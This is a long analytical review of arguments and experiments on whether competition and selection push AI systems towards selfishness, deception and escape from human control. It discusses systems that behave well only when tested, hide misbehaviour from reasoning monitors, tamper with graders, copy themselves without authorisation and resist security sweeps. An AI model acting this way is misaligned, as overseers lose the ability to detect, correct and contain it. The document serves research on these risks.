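Correction can also favour agents that hide their rule-bending. Volkswagen once installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests, and Hendrycks expects some AI systems to behave well only when they are being tested. Some rule-benders might hide their behaviour so well that developers catch only 1% of cases per generation. If one agent in a thousand is initially of this kind and there are no other rule-benders, these agents make up more than half of the population after 83 generations, and their share settles at 89%. A company that saw open rule-bending disappear might wrongly conclude that its methods were working.

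### Who does the selecting

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted to see a model of this kind. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen (2023) says that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80%, and asks how a string of verbal arguments can support such a figure. He points out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asks why Hendrycks doesn't build one.

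The example above only partly answers this. It shows that Hendrycks's mechanism can work under quite ordinary assumptions. But it also supports Cowen's complaint, because the result depends on the advantage of rule-bending and the rate of correction, and the paper estimates neither. It's hard to see how anyone could get from the argument to 80% without estimates of both.

Cowen's more important objection is that humans do the selecting, at least in the early days. People recommend and pay for the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people don't look for ruthless employees, so they probably wouldn't look for ruthless AIs either. This challenges the assumption that rule-benders have any advantage. If customers disliked rule-bending enough that rule-benders spread only 0.9 times as fast as other agents, their share would fall from 10% to less than 0.1%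 in 50 generations, even if developers corrected nothing.

Hendrycks replies that people select what seems useful to them, which isn't always what is useful. If users reward answers they believe are right, a system that repeats their mistakes back to them does well. He also argues that the people choosing are under pressure. A manager may prefer an honest agent but buy the one that wins contracts, because otherwise the firm's rivals will buy it. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, and says that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

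That distinction matters for a forecast, though biologists may not need it, as Godfrey-Smith also says. Whoever controls the copying determines which traits raise fitness, as when people breed dogs. The first reply supports a worry about flattery and hidden faults more than one about open ruthlessness. The second reply is stronger, but its strength depends on the market. A hospital that buys a deceptive system may face lawsuits, while a trading firm might profit from one for years, and Cowen himself wonders whether the finance bots will be the ones to end the world.

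Cowen also suggests that people could control AIs by contract. An owner who can't watch an agent work can pay it for results. If the agent cares only about its average pay, the owner can take a fixed fee and let it keep the rest, so it gains whenever its work improves. An agent that dislikes risk will want steadier pay and will do somewhat less work. If AIs did no work at all, people would stop investing in them.

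This would help only if the owner could measure the right result. Hendrycks describes a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but it scored more points than programs that did. Cowen is unimpressed by Hendrycks's other stories about bad incentives, and thinks the one about people in colonial Delhi breeding cobras to collect a bounty is probably false. The boat race is better evidence, but the researchers noticed what the boat was doing, and if it had been working under a contract, they could have changed the terms.

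Cowen limits both points to the early period, so he could be right about that period and Hendrycks about a later one. Hendrycks expects human choice to matter less as AI systems run power grids and financial markets, because switching them off would become too disruptive, and even less once AI systems design their successors. In the example, m would fall towards zero. The main disagreement about the second premise is whether that will happen.

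### The evidence from the history of AI

Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but nobody could inspect how it chose its moves. Large language models then learned arithmetic and programming from text without anyone planning it. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks argues that at each step developers gave up some understanding and control in return for performance.

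The history is accurate, but it supports the second premise less than it seems to. Deep Blue was easy to understand partly because it could only play chess. More importantly, AI developers adopted the newer methods because they worked better, and opacity was a side effect. Godfrey-Smith describes the same pattern in biology, where a trait with no effect on fitness can spread because the individuals that have it also have another trait that increases fitness. If opacity spread in this way, a method that was both capable and transparent would reverse the trend. Deception would be harder to get rid of if it directly helped a system to spread, because developers would then be working against selection itself. The history up to 2023 contains little evidence that deception helped systems in this way.

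In OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, greater ability came with more rule-bending, as Hendrycks would predict. But OpenAI noticed the problem and shelved the model in September 2026, which is correction in the sense of the example. We can't infer from one case what share of such faults developers catch, especially as this one was fairly visible.

Transparency has also partly recovered. Since late 2024, many leading models have written out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of deception, although it can leave out things that affected the answer. Companies adopted this method mainly because it made models better at difficult problems. Competition thus spread a trait that helps with oversight, for the same reason that it had earlier spread opacity. If reasoning that nobody can read turns out to work better, companies will have the same reason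 to switch to it.

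## Breeding by humans and reproduction outside human control

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich give a more developed version of Cowen's objection that people choose which AI systems spread. They accept that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions but deny that AI will therefore become selfish.

They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. When he argues that AI systems evolve, he means any process that meets the three Lewontin conditions. When he argues that they will become selfish, he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody decides which animals breed. Dog breeding also meets the Lewontin conditions, yet it has produced many gentle and obedient breeds. People killed dogs that attacked them, or at least stopped them from breeding, so aggression lowered a dog's fitness.

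### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He compares populations along several dimensions, which together form what he calls a Darwinian space. Empires are a marginal case because some grow faster than others but they don't clearly reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also some way from the typical case, based on four of these dimensions.

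Evolution needs copying that is very accurate but not perfect. Animal and plant cells make at most about one error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. Computers can copy a file perfectly, so copied AI systems don't vary unless a person or another AI system changes them. Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks for not saying where the changes will come from.

The size of the changes differs too. Wild populations mostly change in small steps, while engineers can replace a whole design at once.

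Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, but AI developers also borrow from one another. A company can copy a rival's idea within months, so lines of descent mix. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection then "loses traction". Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes borrowing as a way to speed up evolution. Bacteria can pick up antibiotic resistance from different kinds of bacteria without waiting for the right mutation, and an AI system might find and add useful code in a similar way. Both views can be right, because borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is more successful, but a method for avoiding oversight would be more dangerous if unrelated systems could share it.

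Foresight is the dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Engineers choose which changes to try and, more importantly, which results to keep. A dog breeder can't control mutations but can still decide which puppies will later breed. Boudry and Friederich add that an AI system that redesigned itself would probably plan the changes, so its evolution wouldn't be blind either. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's argument, but it isn't very reassuring, since an AI system could plan successors that are harder to control.

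### What domestication does and doesn't prevent

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems clearly meet this criterion at present. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and made slightly different copies of itself.

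Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selfishness is unlikely to emerge when the people doing the selecting don't want it.

They don't think market competition makes much difference here. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become far safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. But the comparison favours their side, because nobody can hide a plane crash. They also acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and that nobody fully understands how the systems work inside. Early plant breeders didn't fully understand how their plants worked either, and their potatoes sometimes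 turned out to be poisonous.

Boudry and Friederich are less convincing on deception. Hendrycks warns about systems that behave well only during tests. They reply that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so his argument is close to circular. But systems that bend the rules can spread without any motive to hide if testers happen to miss them. In his later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry gives the example of a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators without the moth knowing it. Boudry and Friederich also say that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and correcting it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. That is a better reply, though it depends on how good the testing is.

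If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and to compete for computing time and money, they would be like domestic animals that have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger to human societies.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this danger is fairly close. In April 2026 they published a paper on "evolvable AI" in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce without human control and the environment determines which persist.

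The program Tierra is a small ecosystem of this kind, safely confined to a computer. Short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites have evolved among them without anybody selecting for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, is harder to classify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such techniques are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the agents reproduce by scoring well on coding tests that humans chose. By the definitions above, he is right that this is breeding.

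Both sides agree that an uncontrolled ecosystem would be dangerous. They disagree about how easily breeders could lose control.

Müller and his co-authors argue that breeding AI differs from breeding animals and crops because developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that allows humans to control other species. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for bigger ears, and neither trait helps a cow or a maize plant to escape. The researchers expect selection for intelligence to make AI systems better at deceiving people and evading control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

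Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and the computers are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. The example supports his view that ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only play chess, however good it gets. As an agent that writes software and uses the internet improves, it gains abilities that would also help it get around its controls, if it ever had a reason to.

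In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, added that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, which makes rare but catastrophic faults hard to find. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its testers can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than three times in 10,000. If people use it a million times a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. Boudry replies that breeders have always worked without understanding how their animals work inside. This is true, but a poisonous potato harms only the few people who eat it, while a fault in a popular AI model can appear at once wherever the model is used.

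The two sides agree most closely about what would happen after an escape. Müller and his co-authors compare attempts to contain evolving AI with antibiotics, which kill ordinary bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a security sweep deletes 99% of ordinary AI copies but only half of the resistant ones, and one copy in a million is resistant at first. Each sweep then multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 50. After three sweeps about 11% of the remaining copies are resistant, and after four about 86% are. The same sweeps might well wipe out a small population of identical copies before any resistance appeared, so acting early would matter a great deal.

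Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, and thinks it is bound to be released at some point, by accident or through malice. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because attackers and defenders have fought over computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good. He also expects docile AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. But he and Friederich had earlier written that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation. Such viruses don't evolve unless a hacker rewrites them, so their history is weak evidence about AI systems that could rewrite themselves.

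Müller and colleagues add that AI systems can already copy themselves without authorisation, including by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They claim that this ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible, not that evolution produced the ability.

Boudry also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One reason is that a parasite usually needs its host, so the comparison is most useful if AI systems continue to need people.

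### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled this dependence mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Their basic unit is an instance, which is enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that inherit the same pattern of behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

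In each generation, an instance is either aligned, spending a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, or self-directed, spending everything on making more copies. "Aligned" describes only an instance's behavior, not its aims. In a normal generation, self-directed instances leave more copies, so one might expect them to take over.

Sometimes, though, a failure hits a whole lineage at once, for example through a fault in its shared infrastructure. This happens with probability p per generation, and the lineage's instances then need to be restored. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The lineage may also have some ability to restore itself, and h is that ability as a fraction of what people can provide.

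Growth compounds, so one very bad generation can cancel many good ones. If people restore only aligned instances and a lineage can't restore itself, a lineage with no aligned instances dies out at its first failure. For such a lineage, helping people works like insurance. It costs something in every normal generation and pays out after a failure. Lo and Zhao calculate the share of aligned instances that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth:

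p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

A negative result means no instances help, and a result above 1 means all of them do. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is highest when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The second term grows when people restore self-directed instances by mistake or when the lineage can restore itself. The table shows the aligned share when failures happen in 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of an instance's resources.

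| Accuracy of human help (s) | No self-restoration (h = 0) | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So even a lineage that depends completely on people may have little reason to help them, and a small amount of independence removes most of that reason.

The results are much better if people also reward aligned instances in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal output, every instance in the fastest-growing lineage helps when (2s − 1)B is at least c. With an accuracy s of 90% and a cost c of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This seems closer to today's market, where customers pay for useful systems every day. But customers reward what looks useful to them, so their accuracy may be lower than they think.

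Lo and Zhao assume that the instances of a lineage act independently, so a lineage can mix the two kinds of behaviour. But copies of one model may well behave alike. If they all act together, the best choice is for all of them to help or for none to. Given the numbers in the table, and without rewards or self-restoration, people would need an accuracy of about 99.4% to make helping the better choice, but every instance would then help.

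AI lineages can also become less dependent on people as the AI population grows. Suppose people can restore only a fixed total number of instances, and a lineage's own ability to restore itself starts at 2% of what people can provide for each instance. If the population grows tenfold, people can provide a tenth as much for each instance, so h rises from 0.02 to 0.2. Even with perfect accuracy, the aligned share falls from about 18% to 0.4%, without any change in technology or behaviour. A lineage may also do better to put effort into restoring itself than into earning people's help.

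Checking AI systems takes effort, and if everyone benefits from it equally, people who don't check do better than those who do. In the model, careful people then become rarer until helping is no longer advantageous. This is the same coordination failure as in the fishing villages. The problem looks harder than it is because carefulness is inherited in the model, whereas a government could fund checking through taxes.

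Lo and Zhao model human survival by assuming that aligned instances raise human population growth, that self-directed ones lower it, and that both effects get stronger as AI systems come to outnumber people. If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, they can't drive humanity to extinction, because as people die, fewer are left to repair AI systems, and the next failures shrink the AI population. This supports Boudry's comparison with parasites, but the comparison fails if the AI population can grow quickly without people. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations of that case, AI systems helped people enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. The outcome depended partly on luck, because early failures held the AI population back and gave the human population time to grow.

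### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

People don't have to rely on rewards while they still control which systems spread. Lo and Zhao therefore add a penalty that reduces how many copies a system leaves if evaluators judge it to be self-directed. They leave out shared failures and rewards, and compare four types of AI:

- A self-directed system puts all its resources into copying itself.
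- A compliant system really helps people.
- A display system only appears to help, and evaluators never catch it.
- An escape system copies itself through channels that humans don't control.

In the example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, appearing to help reduces it by 15% and escaping reduces it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the self-directed and compliant systems. The table gives each type's growth relative to that of a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

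| Type | Penalty of 10% | Penalty of 30% | Penalty of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Compliant | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Display | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Escape | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-directed systems outgrow them despite occasional penalties. Above it, mistaken penalties slow compliant systems so much that display systems overtake them. The range disappears if evaluators are wrong more than about 27% of the time, or if the burden of appearing to help is only 11% instead of 15%.

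The upper limit depends heavily on assuming that evaluators never catch display systems. If they caught these as often as they wrongly punished compliant ones, compliance would beat display at any penalty, because it takes fewer resources. In this example, escape systems wouldn't overtake compliant ones either, even at a penalty of 100%. The model therefore mainly supports looking for systems that fake good behaviour and avoiding punishing honest ones, and it doesn't show that penalties should be mild.

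There is some evidence that the problem is real. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning led the models to hide it instead of stopping. They also describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Neither case involved many generations of competing copies, but both included behaviour that a badly designed penalty could help spread.

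### After humans stop controlling the copying

Lo and Zhao call the end of human control over copying "decoupling". After that, the aligned share moves towards the level the new conditions favour, provided some aligned systems exist. Earlier control affects the number of aligned systems at the start but not their eventual share. If most systems were of the display type, the population was never aligned, and people would discover this only after losing the power to penalise those systems.

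How quickly real alignment would fade depends on what people do next. Suppose they treat all AI systems alike, helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, failures are very rare, and 50 AI generations fit into one human generation of about 25 years. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls by about 92% each human generation. If 99% of systems are aligned at first, about 88% are after 25 years, 37% after 50 years and 4% after 75 years. Somebody who checked after 25 years might think alignment was lasting fairly well.

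The change is far slower if people keep directing their help towards aligned systems. In three simulated cases of this kind, the aligned share of the population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year, to get close to its final level of between 20% and 48%.

Feral animals provide a rough comparison. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can make it harder for them to thrive there but often doesn't prevent their return. One of Boudry's readers commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. In Lo and Zhao's model, tame ancestry like this would delay the loss of alignment, but only continued rewards or targeted help would keep AI systems aligned.

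Several of the model's results depend on quite specific assumptions, as the table shows.

| Result | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| Helping spreads without rewards in normal times | Failures hit whole lineages, people restore aligned systems more often, and AI systems depend on this enough |
| Penalties can be too strong | Evaluators punish some honest systems, while display and escape systems avoid all penalties |
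| Alignment fades after human control ends | The new conditions favour less helping than before, and less aligned types exist |
| AI systems drive humans to extinction | Self-directed AI lowers human population growth, too few systems help, and AI can outgrow humans without their support |
| AI systems can't drive humans to extinction | AI systems can't restore themselves, humans lose the ability to restore them as their own numbers fall, and the harm AI does to human population growth has an upper limit |

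The extinction results are the least secure, because Lo and Zhao assume a link between AI behaviour and human population growth without explaining how it would work. They also lack data on most of the quantities in the model. When they tried 400,000 random combinations of values, without rewards or self-restoration, enough systems helped to sustain humanity in only 2.4% of the combinations. With a reward of 20% in normal times, the figure was 36.4%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of what will happen.

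### Open-weight models with thousands of breeders

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the network, so anyone can download the model, change it and share the result. It is unclear whether this is more like breeding or ecology. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that this process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because so many users influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners produced new varieties without a central plan, and often without meaning to. He also thinks users who want different things will pull models in different directions, which makes it less likely that all the models will become selfish.

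Boudry is right that people make every copy of an ordinary open-weight model, but nobody controls the population as a whole. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can replace the model for all its users. If the model is open, the company can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

Users with different aims may also want some of the same changes. A novelist, a spammer and a security researcher might all prefer a version of a model that refuses fewer requests. That version would be more obedient to its users, so its spread would be more of a reason to worry about misuse than about selfish AI.

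Open weights also weaken the penalties in Lo and Zhao's model. A version that fails a company's evaluation doesn't need to escape, because users can copy it elsewhere. If escaping is no harder than really helping people, no penalty can make the compliant type grow fastest, however accurate the evaluators are.

The answer changes if a user gives an open-weight agent the means to earn money, rent servers and copy itself, and then leaves it alone. A person made the first copy, but after that only the copies that earn enough to pay for their servers persist. A single careless user can start such an ecosystem. If each of 10,000 users had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Boudry's point about many breeders applies to the average user, so it doesn't rule out an escape caused by the most reckless one.

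Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. One possible measure is the number of running copies that no person decided to make. This number is zero for a model that people download and modify, even if there are thousands of versions, but it rises with each new copy of an agent that rents its own servers.

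## Experiments in which AI agents compete

Researchers have begun to test these arguments by making AI agents compete and recording how their behaviour changes. In some experiments, altered copies of successful agents replace agents that do badly. This is natural selection in the strict sense, because it meets the Lewontin conditions. Other experiments train a single model to produce whatever wins, or let an agent change its tactics once it sees what works. Any of these processes can make agents more deceptive, but they leave different evidence. An agent that has worked out that lying helps it win may write this in its reasoning. But if an agent lies because its more honest rivals were eliminated, it may never have reasoned about lying, and a developer who searches its reasoning for a motive could find nothing.

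### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described how parasites arose in Tierra, his ecosystem of self-copying programs. He started with one program, 80 instructions long, in a memory with room for 60,000. Random errors altered some of the copies, and when the memory was full, the system deleted old or defective programs. The parasites were shorter programs that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites appeared later, as did programs that exploited the parasites in turn and others that cooperated or cheated.

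Ray set no test for the programs to pass, because he thought selection by fixed criteria could never be as creative as natural selection. He also ran Tierra only on a simulated computer with its own machine language, so that its programs were just harmless data to the real computer. He warned that programs evolving in a real machine's language might be difficult to eradicate because they would keep changing. But Tierra's programs did no work for anybody, so they are a poor guide to agents that people pay.

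### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to agents that do have a job. In each run, 20 agents solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. A typical problem was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each task.

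Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not fine wrong answers but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and were replaced. Each replacement received a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

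Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was trying to adapt to the market. The agents had no information about how the market paid them, no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback. The model was instructed to vary the prompts, but it had no information about the market either. Selection was still harsh enough that the average starting agent, which got 37% of its answers right and wrote about 310 tokens, would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens in the second.

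| Average of ten runs | At the start | After 25 rounds with fines for errors | After 25 rounds with charges for tokens | After 25 rounds of random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37–38% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 309–312 | 443 | 160 | 383 |

The runs with random replacement isolate the effect of rewriting. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and gave their replacements rewritten versions of other randomly chosen agents' prompts, so an agent's success didn't affect whether its prompt was kept or copied. In terms of the Price equation, these runs measure transmission without selection. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but the rewriting model may also tend to produce more thorough prompts.

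So we can't attribute the whole rise to 94% in the market that fined errors to selection. Accuracy there was 27 percentage points higher than with random replacement, a statistically significant difference. Even this comparison may understate the effect of selection, because that market replaced only about 0.74 agents per round, which gave any bias in the rewriting less time to build up. The market that charged for tokens replaced almost exactly two agents per round, like the control. There, selection worked against the apparent bias and left accuracy 57 points lower.

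The collapse in accuracy is the more interesting result, because nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Models get more sums right when they write out their working, but this uses more tokens. By the end, prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Inaccuracy spread because it accompanied a trait the market rewarded, using fewer tokens. Opacity may have spread in real AI systems in a similar way.

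Boudry could fairly call this breeding, because the researchers set the rules and controlled the copying. But breeders who wanted correct answers as well as cheap ones would not have got them. Customers who checked the sums would have stopped paying, so the result applies best to work that buyers can't or don't check. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task and didn't try a market that priced both accuracy and tokens.

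### Selection among selfish and cooperative agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 people whose AI assistants play games with one another, whereas the arithmetic agents never interacted. Each person chooses one of three models and gives it a selfish or collective attitude, and the model writes a strategy to match. Each person then compares earnings with a randomly chosen person, and is more likely to copy that person's model and attitude if the other person earned more. Each simulation lasts 2,000 generations.

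In one game, players either keep a unit of money or contribute it to a fund, which the game doubles and shares equally. In another, a disaster happens unless at least half the players contribute. In the third, as in the fishing villages' lake, a stock collapses if too many players take too much. The table gives averages from the end of 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total earnings and 100% for the best.

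| Game | Collective attitude, groups of 4 | Collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Large groups do badly partly because each player has little effect. In the shared fund, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups more often consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than players in other groups.

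The choice of model made things worse. When selfish strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini made up most of a group in the shared fund, the group earned nearly the lowest possible total. Yet 65% of people in groups of 64 ended up with that model and attitude, because it earned more than the alternatives when they met. Nobody in the simulation could talk, build a reputation or punish cheats, the usual ways people deal with such problems. The experiment shows that selfishness can spread, but not that it would arise, because the researchers had written the selfish attitude into the choices from the start.

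Cooperation might do better if agents could inspect each other's plans. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs that could read their opponent's code before playing. They told some agents to avoid deception and exploitation, others to deceive where it helped, and others only to maximise their score. They then used each type's average score against each of the others to model how the mix of types would change under replicator dynamics. In this model, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its expected score exceeds the population's average, and shrinks if its score is below average.

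The score-maximisers took over completely in the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt their opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the villages' problem, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, so which type wins depends on the starting mix. No agents reproduced in these experiments. The populations exist only in a calculation that assumes each type keeps scoring as it did in the original matches.

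### Training models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models in the prompts to stay truthful. The audience compared two messages at a time, and the researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

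The table gives the results of training with comments. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. Another model, GPT-4o, classified messages as false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
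| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

(The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Its figures for elections come from different models as well.)

Deception rose in five of the six rows. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But most of the changes were small. Qwen made about four more misleading sales pitches per thousand, and it hardly sold any better. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

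The results were also weaker when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, by 18% on average, and populist language in the campaign statements also increased. Election disinformation did not increase on average.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. However, they never received the products, so the experiment leaves out the main way customers would punish deception, which is to discover a false claim and stop buying.

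This kind of training selects among messages and adjusts a single model, so no population of models evolves. It may still be closer to what companies do, since a company can train a model on sales figures without waiting for rivals to go bankrupt. The company also decides what to reward. When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election content, OpenAI's system blocked the job, though it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

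A later study, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), suggests that the choice of reward matters. Training a model to be honest made it lie less often. Rewarding it for successful deception could make its lies more convincing, but didn't clearly make them more frequent. A short run of another training method, in which the model learned from its own new attempts, had no clear effect.

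### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can also change an agent without training or selection. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and each agent had private information about what it could deliver. After a round of bidding, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. Across six models that had no explicit permission to deceive, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

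The paper concludes that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means one that rare alternatives can't displace from a population. The experiment can't establish this, because it had no population and each agent rewrote its instructions only once. The agents also said something false in at least 84% of sessions before the rewriting, so most of the lying was already there.

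Agents steered towards honesty could also win, and in one case won every contract. But some of them made more than five distinct false claims per session, concentrated in fewer turns, compared with fewer than four for agents without this steering. The honesty-guided strategies also worked less well in new scenarios, where agents based on the Qwen model won 67% of contracts, compared with 100% when steered towards deception.

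What agents compete for can matter as much as how hard they compete. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) tested agents that had no instructions on how to behave. Attacks made up 9–14% of their actions when they competed to survive, but they did not attack at all when all of them survived and they competed for mates.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents reproduced without being told to, and interprets this as an intrinsic drive. We can't attribute the behavior to selection within the experiment, because food was plentiful and few agents died. The models may have learned it from their training on human writing, which often describes living things reproducing.

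### Experiments in which cooperation won

Cooperation has sometimes won under real selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one agent can give money to another, who receives twice the amount. No two agents met twice, so a generous agent could benefit only if its reputation led others to be generous to it. The richer half survived each game, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

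Over ten generations, societies of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and to punish those that gave nothing. Agents based on GPT-4o became less trusting. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The agents knew that only the richest would survive, so they could plan for it. The experiment also had no runs with random survival, so it couldn't show how much of the change came from selection. Pilgrim and colleagues added their random replacements to provide this comparison.

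In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents lived as prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and children inherited their parents' moral type. Each run started with two agents of each type. The type that helped everybody survived to the end of 12 of the 20 runs, and the selfish type survived in only four. When agents couldn't see each other's type, the helpful type survived in all four runs and the selfish type in none.

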